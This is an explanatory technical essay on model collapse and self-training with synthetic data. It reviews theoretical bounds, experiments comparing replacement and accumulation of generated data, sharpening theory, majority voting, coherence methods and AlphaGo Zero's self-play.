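A different rule escapes the floor. The learner has the previous model, so it can compare each label with the one that model would have given. Labels from the model always match, so a label that contradicts it must be real. Agreement proves nothing, because the label could have come from either source. Amin and colleagues train a second classifier to recognise where the previous model is wrong, and then reverse the model's answers there. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error after $t$ batches is at most of order

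$$\sqrt{\frac{d_{\mathrm{VC}}}{\alpha\, n\, t}}$$

where $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$ is the VC dimension. The real share enters to the first power instead of squared, because each contradiction identifies its own source.

Halving this bound takes four times the data, compared with twice for noise-free labels. As the model improves, it makes fewer mistakes, so the next batch contains fewer contradictions to learn from. The guarantee also assumes that some rule in the class is perfect, and it sets no limit on computation. It therefore shows that the data contain the necessary information, but not that anyone could extract it at the scale of a language model.

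### How poor synthetic data stops progress

So far, the generated data has come from a known model that improves along with the learner. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studies a harsher case, in which a fixed share of the data comes from a source that stays wrong and the learner treats all examples alike.

Their setting is linear regression with $d$ weights. Real labels follow the true weights, while synthetic labels follow weights that are off by some vector $\delta$. Let $c^2$ be the average squared difference between the labels that the two sets of weights would give, before noise. If a share $q$ of the examples is synthetic, least squares with plenty of data settles on a compromise, the true weights plus $q\delta$. For $n$ examples with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the squared prediction error is then about

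$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + q^2 c^2$$

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse and warn that a synthetic share as small as 1% can cause it.

A small contamination matters only when the data set is very large. With 100 weights and both $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ equal to 1, a 1% share sets a floor of 0.0001, and the first term does not fall that low until the data set reaches a million examples. A 10% share raises the floor to 0.01, which the first term reaches at 10,000 examples.

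The result also depends on $c^2$ staying fixed. A generator fitted to $n$ real examples has a $c^2$ of about $\sigma^2 d/n$, so if its training set grows in step with the learner's, both terms fall at the same rate and the error has no floor. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the claim that collapse persists unless the synthetic share goes to zero, pointing out that a constant share of real data is sufficient to avoid collapse but not necessary. The two sides are partly describing different situations, one a corpus polluted by a source that never improves and the other a chain of models that stays close to the truth.

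The experiments with language models fit a weaker claim. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on a mix of simple children's stories and stories written by a model of the same size. The synthetic stories made the loss fall more slowly as the training set grew. The researchers expected a plateau or a much worse scaling exponent, but inferred this from the theory.

### Weighting and discarding

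A learner that can tell the sources apart can give synthetic examples less weight. In the regression setting with a fixed $c^2$, where the synthetic source stays wrong, Dohmatob and colleagues find that any fixed positive weight on synthetic data leaves an error that more data doesn't remove, and that the best weight goes to zero as the data set grows, which amounts to discarding the synthetic data.

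Weighting pays when the generator is refitted every round. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, consider a learner that receives a fresh real batch each time and generates more data from its last model, but can no longer use its old real data, for example because a privacy law requires its deletion. For a single mean, with $n$ real readings per round and $kn$ generated ones, let $w$ be the weight on the real batch. If each reading has variance 1, the error variance $V$ settles where

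$$V = \frac{w^2}{n} + (1-w)^2\left(V + \frac{1}{kn}\right)$$

The best weight on the real batch satisfies $kw^2 = 1 - w$, and at that weight $V = w/n$. With equal amounts of real and generated data, $w$ is 0.618 and the estimate is as good as one from 1.62 fresh batches, compared with 1.5 for plain pooling, where $w = 0.5$. With nine generated readings for each real one, the best $w$ is 0.28 and the estimate is as good as one from 3.5 fresh batches, compared with 1.9 for plain pooling.

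He and colleagues prove that the same weights are best for large samples in a broad family of regression models and in estimating a distribution of unknown shape. Synthetic data can also hurt if it gets too much weight. In the mean example with equal amounts of fresh and synthetic data, adding the synthetic data is better than using the fresh batch alone only if its weight is below two thirds. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) extends the analysis to regressions with more parameters than examples. With one generated label for each real one, the best weight on the real labels is always at least one half.

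The last model retains only some of the information in the deleted real batches, so the benefit levels off at 1.62 batches. A learner that kept its real data would have 100 batches after 100 rounds.

### How to discount a corpus of uncertain origin

These results suggest a way to estimate what a mixed corpus is worth.

1. Divide the corpus into parts with a similar origin, such as by date and website. Text from before language models were in use has a real share of 100%.
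2. Estimate the real share of each part. A detector that is wrong 5% of the time in both directions marks 5% of a purely generated part as real, and another 0.9 points for each percentage point of real text. If it marks 14% as real, the share is about 10%. Low shares are hard to measure. A result of 5.9% suggests a share of 1%, but if the detector actually passes 6% of generated text, there may be no real text at all.
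3. Multiply the size of each part by the square of its real share. If there is a detector verdict on every example, divide the part by verdict first and count each pile separately.
4. Check whether the model that wrote the generated text is available. The squared count assumes that the learner can subtract that model's contribution. Kanabar and Gastpar describe the case of unknown generators as open. A cautious user would then compare a sample with text of certain origin to estimate $c^2$, and drop a part if it would raise the floor $q^2c^2$ above the error that the training is meant to reach.

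The table applies the first three steps to an invented corpus of a million examples, again with a detector that is wrong 5% of the time.

| Part | Examples | Real share | Real examples | Effective size | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older text | 200,000 | 100% | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Recent edited sites | 500,000 | 40% | 200,000 | 80,000 | 176,400 |
| Recent open forums | 300,000 | 5% | 15,000 | 750 | 7,100 |
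| Total | 1,000,000 | | 415,000 | 280,750 | 383,500 |

The effective size replaces the raw count in the formula for speed. Without a detector, another million forum posts would double the raw count of this corpus but add only 2,500 to its effective size, which would lower the standard error by about 0.4%.

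## Compare the calculations with collapse experiments

The formulas for means, Gaussians and linear regression predict that error grows without limit when new synthetic data replaces the earlier data, and levels off when it is added to the earlier data. Neural networks don't satisfy several of the assumptions behind these formulas, so only experiments can show whether their error behaves the same way.

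### Replacement and accumulation in small networks

The best-known experiment is by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter language model, on Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower set of text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average log-loss per token. A perplexity of 34 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34.

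Each later generation trained on text from the one before, which was given the original articles in blocks of 64 tokens and generated the next 64 after each block. When later training sets contained no real text, perplexity on real articles rose, though the models still learned part of the task. The paper gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline in performance was minor when every training set included a random tenth of the real text.

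This is a poor test of the replacement formulas for two reasons. The models generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling, so unusual wording was missing from the first generated text onwards. Every generation also started from the parameters of a model already fine-tuned on the real articles, so some information from those articles remained even though they were no longer in the training set.

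Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a new network from scratch in every generation, which matches the calculation more closely. They treated TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories, as the real data, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories. The table gives the log-loss, in nats per token, on stories the models had not seen.

| Model and setting | First model | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement | Tenth, replacement |
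|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Same, sampling temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Same, a fifth of the data | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 3.72 |
| Same, a fifth of the data, three passes | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | |

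At a temperature of 1.0, a model samples tokens according to its own probabilities, and below 1.0 it picks the likelier tokens more often than those probabilities imply. At 0.3, two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% appear 79% and 21% of the time. If the next model learns those frequencies and also samples at 0.3, the split becomes 99% and 1%. This bias repeats in every generation and does far more damage than random error. A loss of 9.85 is close to the 10.8 of a model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens. Under accumulation, the same low temperature did almost no harm.

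The other two comparisons were less clear-cut. A diffusion model (a network that generates by removing noise step by step) learned the shapes of drug molecules from 40,000 examples. Over eight generations of replacement, its loss jumped when it first trained on generated data and then hardly changed, whereas the formula predicts a steady climb. Under accumulation, the loss stayed roughly constant. For faces, the researchers used a variational autoencoder, which compresses images to a short code and rebuilds them. Under replacement, the model ended up generating essentially one face. Accumulation greatly slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

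### A fixed training budget

Training on all the accumulated data takes more compute with every generation. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, kept all the data but trained each model on a random subset of constant size. They tried this in five settings: estimating Gaussians, kernel density estimation (which places a small bump of probability on every data point), linear regression, fine-tuning a language model, and pretraining one on TinyStories.

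In all five, the loss on real data with a fixed budget was between the losses under replacement and full accumulation. It usually levelled off at a higher value than with full accumulation. This order agrees with the calculation for a single mean, where the error variance settles at about 2.9 times its first-fit value with a fixed budget and 1.64 times with full accumulation.

They also compared replacement and accumulation on much larger networks, Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Over ten generations of fine-tuning on about 12,500 instructions and responses, the loss rose under replacement and stayed stable under accumulation. For Gaussians, they proved that accumulation preserves most of the variance that replacement destroys. The model's average variance settles at 84% of the original with ten samples per generation, and at 99.8% with a thousand.

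In kernel density estimation, adding generated points unexpectedly lowered the loss on some data sets below what real data alone achieved. Kazdan and colleagues think the generated points fill the gaps between the real ones, which would improve performance without adding information. They also report that a little synthetic data can help when real data are scarce, but any amount hurts when real data are ample.

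### Three rounds with OLMo-2

Most of these experiments use small networks or narrow tasks. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) used OLMo-2, a family of general language models whose developers publish the pretraining text. They could therefore measure how well a model still predicted that text.

The experiments used the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the current model generated a billion tokens and was then pretrained further on them. Each text began either with no prompt or with the first 3 or 64 tokens of a passage from the pretraining data. Nothing checked or scored the generated text. The score in the table is the average over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

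| Training | 7B score | 7B perplexity | 13B score | 13B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.9 | 11.04 | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| Three rounds, no prompt | 58.6 | 11.84 | 63.6 | 10.24 |
| Three rounds, 3-token prompts | 58.4 | 11.99 | 63.1 | 10.07 |
| Three rounds, 64-token prompts | 59.0 | 12.01 | 63.6 | 10.12 |

The average score fell in every round of all six chains. Perplexity improved only once, from 9.61 to 9.32, after the larger model's first round without a prompt. That improvement is doubtful, because what appears to be the same pair of models has perplexities of 10.50 and 10.60 in the paper's control experiment.

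The larger model lost more points, but it also trained with a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), so its size may not be the reason. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger models amplified collapse, but the largest of Gerstgrasser's Llama models deteriorated least.

Nakamura and colleagues then looked for the cause. They generated three billion tokens with the 7B model, sorted the texts by how predictable they were to the model, and trained on each third separately. The middle third left the average score at 59.9, where it had started, and the other two lowered it slightly. They also found that the generated texts became more similar to one another over the rounds, but this did not explain the scores, because the 7B chain with 64-token prompts ended with the most similar texts and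 the best score. Finally, they asked GPT-4o to compare generated passages with original ones as training material. GPT-4o chose the original text over text from the 7B model without a prompt 86% of the time in the first round and 98% in the third. They conclude that poor text quality was a major factor.

To rule out a fault in the training method, they also continued pretraining on a billion tokens of real text. With the curated mixture that OLMo-2's developers use for the second stage of pretraining, the 7B model's score rose from 59.9 to 60.6. The 13B model's stayed at 65.3, compared with 64.5 after a round on its own text. So the larger model failed to improve on the curated text as well, but its score fell only after training on its own text. In a further control, which used text from the first-stage mixture, the 7B model scored 66.3, higher than the 13B model. I find that hard to believe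 after a billion more tokens of familiar text, and I would not draw any conclusions from it.

The paper attributes other researchers' reports of self-improvement to pipelines in which people "inject external intelligence". The distinction between closed and open loops makes that plausible. But the experiments only show that training on unselected text fails. They did not test whether adding an outside signal improves the result.

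### Gains from unselected text

Unprompted self-training had the opposite result for some models in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*. Alemohammad and colleagues trained each model on five million tokens of its own text, repeated 40 times. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved on tests of reasoning, mathematics and code. Some gains lasted, but the largest gain on school mathematics, from text sampled at temperature 1.25, soon decayed. Under the same procedure, LLaMA-3.2-1B improved a little on multiple-choice comprehension, did not improve on mathematics, and got substantially worse at code.

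They attribute the difference to compatibility, meaning that a corpus helps if training on it strengthens abilities the student already has from pretraining. Usefulness therefore depends on both the corpus and the student. The main evidence is the ranking already mentioned, in which a model's own text helped most and a relative's came next. For the small Qwen model, text from the larger Qwen2.5-7B helped more than text from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model with a different training recipe, and text from LLaMA-3.2-1B often did harm. Qwen's text did not help the LLaMA student more than LLaMA's own text did, so it was not better for every student.

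Two simpler explanations for the gain on the mathematics test failed. Removing the samples that most resembled the test made almost no difference, and the probability the student assigned to the text did not matter either. At temperature 1.25, the Qwen student's average loss was 9.10 nats per token on its own text and 9.01 on LLaMA's, yet only its own text improved its reasoning. A loss of 9.10 corresponds to a perplexity of about 9,000, so most of this text must have been close to random even by the probabilities of the model that generated it. The content of such text seems unlikely to explain the benefit, which may instead come from how training on it shifts the model's probabilities.

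Compatibility remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not measure whether a compatible corpus moves the parameters in a useful direction. Shared ancestry is only a rough guide to compatibility. If the only way to recognise a compatible corpus is to train on it and see whether real test scores rise, compatibility can only explain gains after they occur.

The two results can both be right because the training differed so much. The Qwen and LLaMA students had one round of training at a learning rate of one millionth, while the 7B OLMo-2 model had three rounds at a peak rate 60 times higher. Still, each result rules out the broadest reading of the other. OLMo-2's average score fell after it trained on its own text, which should be the most compatible source available. So a model's own output does not help in general, as the LLaMA student also shows. The Qwen gains show that an unselected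 corpus need not lower every score.

How much training changes the model clearly matters. Alemohammad and colleagues also trained two Pythia models. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the 6.9-billion-parameter model gained about 2.5 points on a science question test and 1.5 on a sentence completion test. At a tenth of that rate, it hardly changed. The one-billion-parameter model, trained at the higher rate, improved briefly and then declined. Running OLMo-2 for one round at these lower rates would be the obvious way to find out whether the results disagree because the models differ or because training changed them by different amounts.

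The real-text comparisons differ too. For Qwen, a matched amount of public multilingual text did worse than the model's own output on mathematics and code. For the 7B OLMo-2 model, a curated mixture did better than the model's own output. The categories "real" and "generated" are therefore too coarse when the measure is a benchmark score, because a billion tokens of text can raise or lower the score depending on how suitable the text is.

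Across both studies, training on generated text made OLMo-2 and the Pythia models worse at predicting real text, except when it hardly changed them.

### What counts as collapse, and whether replacement is realistic

Whether any of these models collapsed depends on the definition of collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in the literature, which fall into three families. Under three of them, a model collapses if its average error on real data rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. Four concern the shape of the model's distribution: its variance shrinks towards zero, whole groups of real data disappear or blur together, rare data disappear, or the model produces data unlike anything real. The last defines collapse as a change in the scaling law, so that more data brings less improvement than before.

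The 2023 preprint of Shumailov's paper uses more than one meaning of collapse. It defines collapse as the loss of rare data and the blurring of groups, but its theorem about Gaussians proves that the average error grows without limit because the mean drifts, not because rare data are lost. In its language-model experiment, perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model, so these models had not collapsed by the theorem's definition. The preprint still calls the result collapse because later generations wrote sentences that the original model would never have produced.

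Schaeffer and colleagues' second objection is that developers add generated text to their older data instead of replacing it. Training sets have grown over time. Meta, for example, trained successive Llama models on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, an essay on gwern.net, calls the collapse results inapplicable to all real training. That claim is too strong because, as the same essay points out, developers lose old training data to expired licences, privacy law and deletion, and a former model's output may then be all that is left. The weekly loop could also involve replacement, if each week's model trains only on the latest million solutions. Objections based on web-scale pretraining do not apply when a team retrains only on its own recent output.

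Their argument from timescales is also limited, because it considers only total collapse, the last stage of a process that begins immediately for rare items. The time to total collapse grows with the size of the data set, so they estimate that, with about a quadrillion tokens of text available, people could train trillions of models before noticing its onset. But a word that occurs once has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation, whatever the size of the corpus.

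This is the best reply to the optimists, and Schaeffer and colleagues largely accept it. They expect the average error to stay under control and rare data to disappear, at an unknown rate. That disappearance may barely show in the average. If 1% of texts concern rare subjects and the loss on them rises by 5 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.05 nats, which is less than the drop that accumulating data produced in the loss of the smallest GPT-2 model.

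There is little direct evidence from language models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says, citing earlier work, that performance on rare names and topics declines early. The missing glasses are a clear example in images, although the same network could still reconstruct glasses in a photograph it was given, so it could still represent them even though it had stopped producing them. In text, the larger Pythia model was tested on 40,000 openings from documents it had trained on. It completed about 540 prose passages word for word at first and about 34 afterwards, while its test scores rose. But recalling a passage exactly is not the same as knowing a rare fact. For the 7B OLMo-2 model without prompts, the score on the test that depends most on factual recall fell furthest, from 29.0 to 26.0, but the larger model shows no such pattern.

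### Which predictions held

Most of the predictions were right about the direction of the effects. Replacing old data with generated data raised the loss of every network trained from scratch, accumulating data kept the loss low for text and molecules, and a fixed budget gave losses in between. Low-temperature sampling, which repeats the same bias, did more damage than random error. Face images were a partial exception, since their error kept rising even when data accumulated.

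The sizes were wrong, often by a large factor. For a regular model, each generation of replacement should add about $d/(2n)$ nats to the log-loss, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of examples. Counting tokens as examples, the small GPT-2 model has 9 million parameters and 470 million examples, so three generations should add about 0.03. They added 0.57. The other TinyStories runs allow more tests of the same formula:

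| Change | Predicted effect on the rise by the fourth model | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the data | five times larger | 0.65 instead of 0.57 |
| Llama 2 with 126 instead of 12 million parameters | about ten times larger | 0.52 instead of 0.66 |
| Replacement with growing batches | 36% of the rise with constant batches | 63% |
| Ten generations instead of four | three times larger | 1.9 times |

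If random error from finite samples were the main cause, using a fifth of the data would have made the rise much larger. Shumailov and colleagues list two other sources of error: the network may be unable to represent the data exactly, and the training method may not find the best fit. The formulas leave out these two sources, which seem to have mattered more than sampling in these runs. The experiments do not separate their effects. Making three passes over the data instead of one changed the rise only from 0.65 to 0.63, so too little training is not the whole explanation.

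For OLMo-2, by contrast, the same formula overestimates the rise in loss. It predicts a rise of 3.5 nats per round for the 7B model, but the measured rise was between 0.02 and 0.03. The formula is far outside its valid range here because the model has seven times as many parameters as new tokens. The model also continued training from its existing parameters instead of starting afresh, so it kept most of what it had learned from real text.

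The prediction for accumulation also had the wrong sign. Under the single-mean formula, the fourth model's excess loss should be 42% higher than the first's, but total loss fell in all the TinyStories runs. The theory assumes that the first fit uses its data fully, and one pass of training does not. With a fifth of the stories, adding three generated data sets lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, whereas training on the same real stories three times lowered it to 1.99. Much of the benefit of accumulation here probably comes from longer training, and a developer could have gotten it from the original data.

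For the weekly loop, the formulas can therefore rank the ways of handling old data, but they cannot give the rate of decline. Measuring that rate requires a trial run of the same model, with the same learning rate and sampling method, checked against real text that includes rare subjects.

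## Estimate the gain possible without new information

A closed loop cannot teach a model new facts about the world, but it can raise the model's score by making the model give good answers more often when it already gives them occasionally. The possible gain depends on how often the model's preferred answers are right. The more rarely the model produces those answers, the more samples the loop needs.

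Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, can miss a model's most probable answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each of those answers has a probability of 0.30. After B there is only one continuation, so that answer has a probability of 0.40. Greedy decoding starts with A, so it misses the 0.40 answer. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but there are far too many possible long answers to check one by one.

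### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) built a theory on this difference in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They define sharpening as training that shifts a model towards the answers it already scores highest. The score can be any that comes from the model alone, and their theorems use the log-probability of the whole answer.

Let $\pi_{\text{base}}$ be the original model and $y^*(x)$ its most probable answer to question $x$. A new model $\hat\pi$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-sharpened if

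$$P_x\left[\hat\pi(y^*(x) \mid x) \ge 1-\delta\right] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the new model gives the old model's top answer at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of questions. The definition does not depend on whether answers are correct, so sharpening raises the score only if the top answers tend to be right. In practice, any $\delta$ below one half is enough, because greedy decoding always finds an answer with more than half the probability.

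Huang, Block and colleagues measure an algorithm's efficiency by the number of sample-and-evaluate queries it makes. Each query draws one answer from the original model and returns the probability the model assigns to it. An algorithm that draws $N$ answers to each of $n$ questions uses $m = nN$ queries, which is a lower bound on its running time.

### What coverage costs

If an answer has probability $q$, then $N$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-q)^N$. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the number of draws must be

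$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

The last column of the table applies this to the million solutions that the weekly loop generates.

| Probability of the answer | Draws for a 95% chance | Questions that a million draws can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 34,500 |
| 1% | about 300 | about 3,300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 330 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | none |

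If the loop spent all its draws on one question, it would still miss a one-in-a-million answer 37% of the time.

The theory summarises coverage across questions in a single number, the coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

A high coefficient means poor coverage. If the top answer has a probability of 1/10 on half the questions and 1/1,000 on the other half, the coefficient is 505, and almost all of it comes from the harder half.

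The simplest sharpening algorithm draws $N$ answers to each question, keeps the most probable one and trains the model to imitate it. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that it succeeds with probability at least $1-\rho$ if the number of queries is of order

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of different models that training could produce. One of these must match the distribution of the selected answers.

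One factor of $1/\varepsilon$ comes from the draws per question. At most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions can have a top answer rarer than $\varepsilon/C_{\text{cov}}$, since otherwise the average would exceed $C_{\text{cov}}$. Drawing somewhat more than $C_{\text{cov}}/\varepsilon$ answers per question therefore finds the top answer on nearly all the other questions. The second factor comes from the number of questions the model needs to learn to imitate those answers.

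They also prove a lower bound. For the hardest families of models, any algorithm that sharpens to $\delta$ below one half needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2\,(1+\log(C/\varepsilon))}$$

queries, where $C$ is the largest coverage coefficient in the family. Apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on $\delta$, the two bounds agree. If the top answers become ten times rarer, sharpening costs about ten times as much. A variant that draws more answers to harder questions escapes the lower bound and reduces $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$.

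The formulas are more useful for such comparisons than for absolute numbers. A network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has a $\log|\Pi|$ of up to 78 billion. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the upper bound would require trillions of questions, while the benchmarks in the experiments contain thousands.

A model's most likely answer is also often too improbable to find by sampling. A solution of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.93, has a total probability of about one in two million. Huang, Block and colleagues therefore extend their results to a looser goal, which accepts any answer whose log-probability is close to the maximum and requires much less coverage.

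### What exploration changes

For some families of models, a learner can use the probabilities of a few answers to infer a lot about the rest. Suppose an answer consists of 20 independent yes-or-no choices, and the model prefers one option by two to one each time. The top answer has a probability of $(2/3)^{20}$, about one in 3,300, so a 95% chance of drawing it takes about 10,000 attempts. But the log-probability of an answer is a constant plus 20 separate contributions, one for each choice. From the probabilities of 21 well-chosen answers, the learner can calculate the constant and every contribution, and so find the top answer even if the model has never produced it.

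Huang, Block and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for an algorithm that deliberately tries unfamiliar answers. Their bound replaces the coverage coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ with one that measures how hard it is to predict untried answers from those already tried. If the log-probability is, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the new coefficient is roughly proportional to $d$, while $C_{\text{cov}}$ can grow exponentially with $d$.

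The result also requires that the top answer be more probable than the runner-up by a fixed factor, that the log-probabilities be bounded, and that the algorithm be able to query the probability of any answer, including those it has not drawn. The theorem limits the number of queries but not the computation needed to find the best-fitting model, which may be the hardest step in practice. It does not show that large language models have a small coefficient, so a forecast should not assume that exploration removes the dependence on coverage.

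### Sharpening in practice

In experiments without training, Huang, Block and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question from GPT-3.5 and from small models such as Microsoft's Phi-3 family, then chose the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. This method was more accurate than drawing a single ordinary sample for every combination of model and task. It also beat greedy decoding on at least one task for every model, but not in every combination.

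Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 draws. In some cases, more draws lowered the score, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to indicate quality or because the method favoured short answers. Short answers have higher probabilities because they contain fewer tokens, but they left out reasoning that the model needed.

The models almost always gave at least one correct answer in 50 draws. On the multiple-choice tasks, this is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because random guessing among four options would almost certainly be right at least once in 50 tries.

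Huang, Block and colleagues then trained two models on their own most probable answers. Compared with greedy decoding by the original model, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic questions and 2% on school mathematics. Mistral-7B gained 9% on competition mathematics, with an uncertainty of almost 6 points. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers trained only the combinations of model and task that had looked promising without training, and they report the best version from each run. If they chose that version by its test score, they also used outside information.

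### The ceiling on majority voting

Many different solutions can lead to the same final answer. Majority voting counts final answers, so it adds up the probabilities of all the solutions that agree. In the same experiments, majority voting generally improved accuracy more than choosing the most probable solution did.

With enough votes, the accuracy of majority voting approaches the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is right. Suppose that share is 70%, and the model gives the right answer 60% of the time on those questions and 20% of the time on the rest. A single attempt is then right 48% of the time, while voting approaches 70%. A model that learns to reproduce the voted answers can approach 70% on its first attempt.

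A second round of voting would return the same answers. On the other 30% of questions, the chance of the right answer would have fallen from 20% to zero, so no later vote could recover it.

The number of votes needed depends on the gap between the top two answers. If they split 60 to 40, it takes about 65 votes to pick the more frequent one 95% of the time. If they split 51 to 49, it takes about 6,800.

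Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known early test of training on votes, in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and questions from existing training sets without the answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each question. They kept every solution whose answer matched the majority answer, rewrote each in four formats, and trained the model on these for 10,000 steps of 32 examples each.

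The table gives the accuracy with majority voting before and after training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 82.1% |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 78.2% | 83.0% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| ANLI-A3 (whether one text follows from another) | 63.4% | 67.9% |

The original model scored 56.5% on GSM8K without voting. After training, accuracy with a single solution per question was close to the original model's accuracy with voting, and sometimes better. The ceiling argument predicts this. But voting with the trained model exceeded the old ceiling by 4.4 to 7.7 points on all four tests.

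That is consistent with the argument, which applies to a fixed set of questions and a model that only copies the votes. These tests used new questions, on which training can change which answer is most frequent. If a quarter of the votes are wrong but the errors follow no pattern, a learner can pick up the method behind the correct votes and be right more often than the votes are. The data also favoured this outcome, because wrong majorities usually included fewer of the 32 solutions and so contributed fewer training examples.

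A developer can therefore get a first estimate of what training on votes will achieve by measuring the original model's voting accuracy on a labelled test. The trained model could exceed this estimate, but if the original model's errors are systematic, training will reinforce them, and the true limit may be close to the estimate.

The experiment used some outside input, because people had written the questions and the worked examples in the prompts. In a variant, the model wrote its own worked examples and scored 74.2% on GSM8K. The best earlier method without human examples, combined with voting, had reached 70.1%.

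### Guarantees from coherence

A model can also learn from inconsistencies in its own outputs. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) call a model coherent if its outputs stay consistent when a question changes without changing the task, such as when it is reworded. Their method replaces a model with the nearest coherent one. They proved that if the truth is itself coherent, this replacement cannot increase the expected distance from the truth, for a family of measures that includes squared error and KL divergence.

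For squared error, the reason is Pythagoras's theorem. If $p$ is the model's output, $c$ the nearest coherent output and $t$ the truth, then

$$\|p-t\|^2 = \|p-c\|^2 + \|c-t\|^2$$

so moving from $p$ to $c$ lowers the squared error by exactly $\|p-c\|^2$. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 under one wording of a question and 0.4 under another. The nearest coherent output is 0.65 for both. If the right answer is yes, the total squared error falls from 0.370 to 0.245. If it is no, the error falls from 0.970 to 0.845. The reduction is 0.125 either way, so a developer can calculate it without knowing the answer.

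The guarantee does not cover accuracy. Before the change, the model favoured yes under one wording and no under the other, so one of its two answers was right. Afterwards it favours yes under both wordings, so its answers are either both right or both wrong.

This gain also cannot exceed the model's original inconsistency in total. A second correction changes nothing, because the first has already made the model coherent. The method requires knowing which questions are equivalent, and if people supply the pairs, that knowledge is outside information.

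### AlphaGo Zero

Much larger gains are possible when computation can keep producing better answers. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. The rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, so the program's gains came from computation. Nobody can work out all of these moves, because there are about $10^{170}$ legal positions.

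The program starts with a network whose parameters are random. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a tree search runs 1,600 simulations. Each follows a promising line of play to a new position, which the network evaluates. The share of simulations that try a move becomes that move's new probability, and the new probabilities usually favour stronger moves than the network's own. The program uses these probabilities to choose its move, and the rules determine the winner at the end of the game.

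The network then trains to predict the search's probabilities and the winner, and the improved network guides the next round of searches. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that each round made the program slightly stronger, which improved the games it learned from.

AlphaGo Zero could keep improving where repeated voting stalls because its search works out the consequences of moves under the rules, whereas a vote only counts answers the model already gives. Its training loop is open in the sense used here, because the rules determine the result of every game, but it uses no measurements of the world.

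| | First run | Second run, larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 3 days | 40 days |
| Games against itself | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Games per second | 19 | 8 |
| Positions in training, counting repeats | 1.4 billion | 6.3 billion |
| Most that the results of the games could convey | 0.6 megabytes | 3.6 megabytes |

The last row counts one bit per game, for who won. It does not measure what the program learned, because the network also trained on the search's probabilities. A 200-move game has one result but supplies 200 sets of probabilities, each covering up to 362 possible moves.

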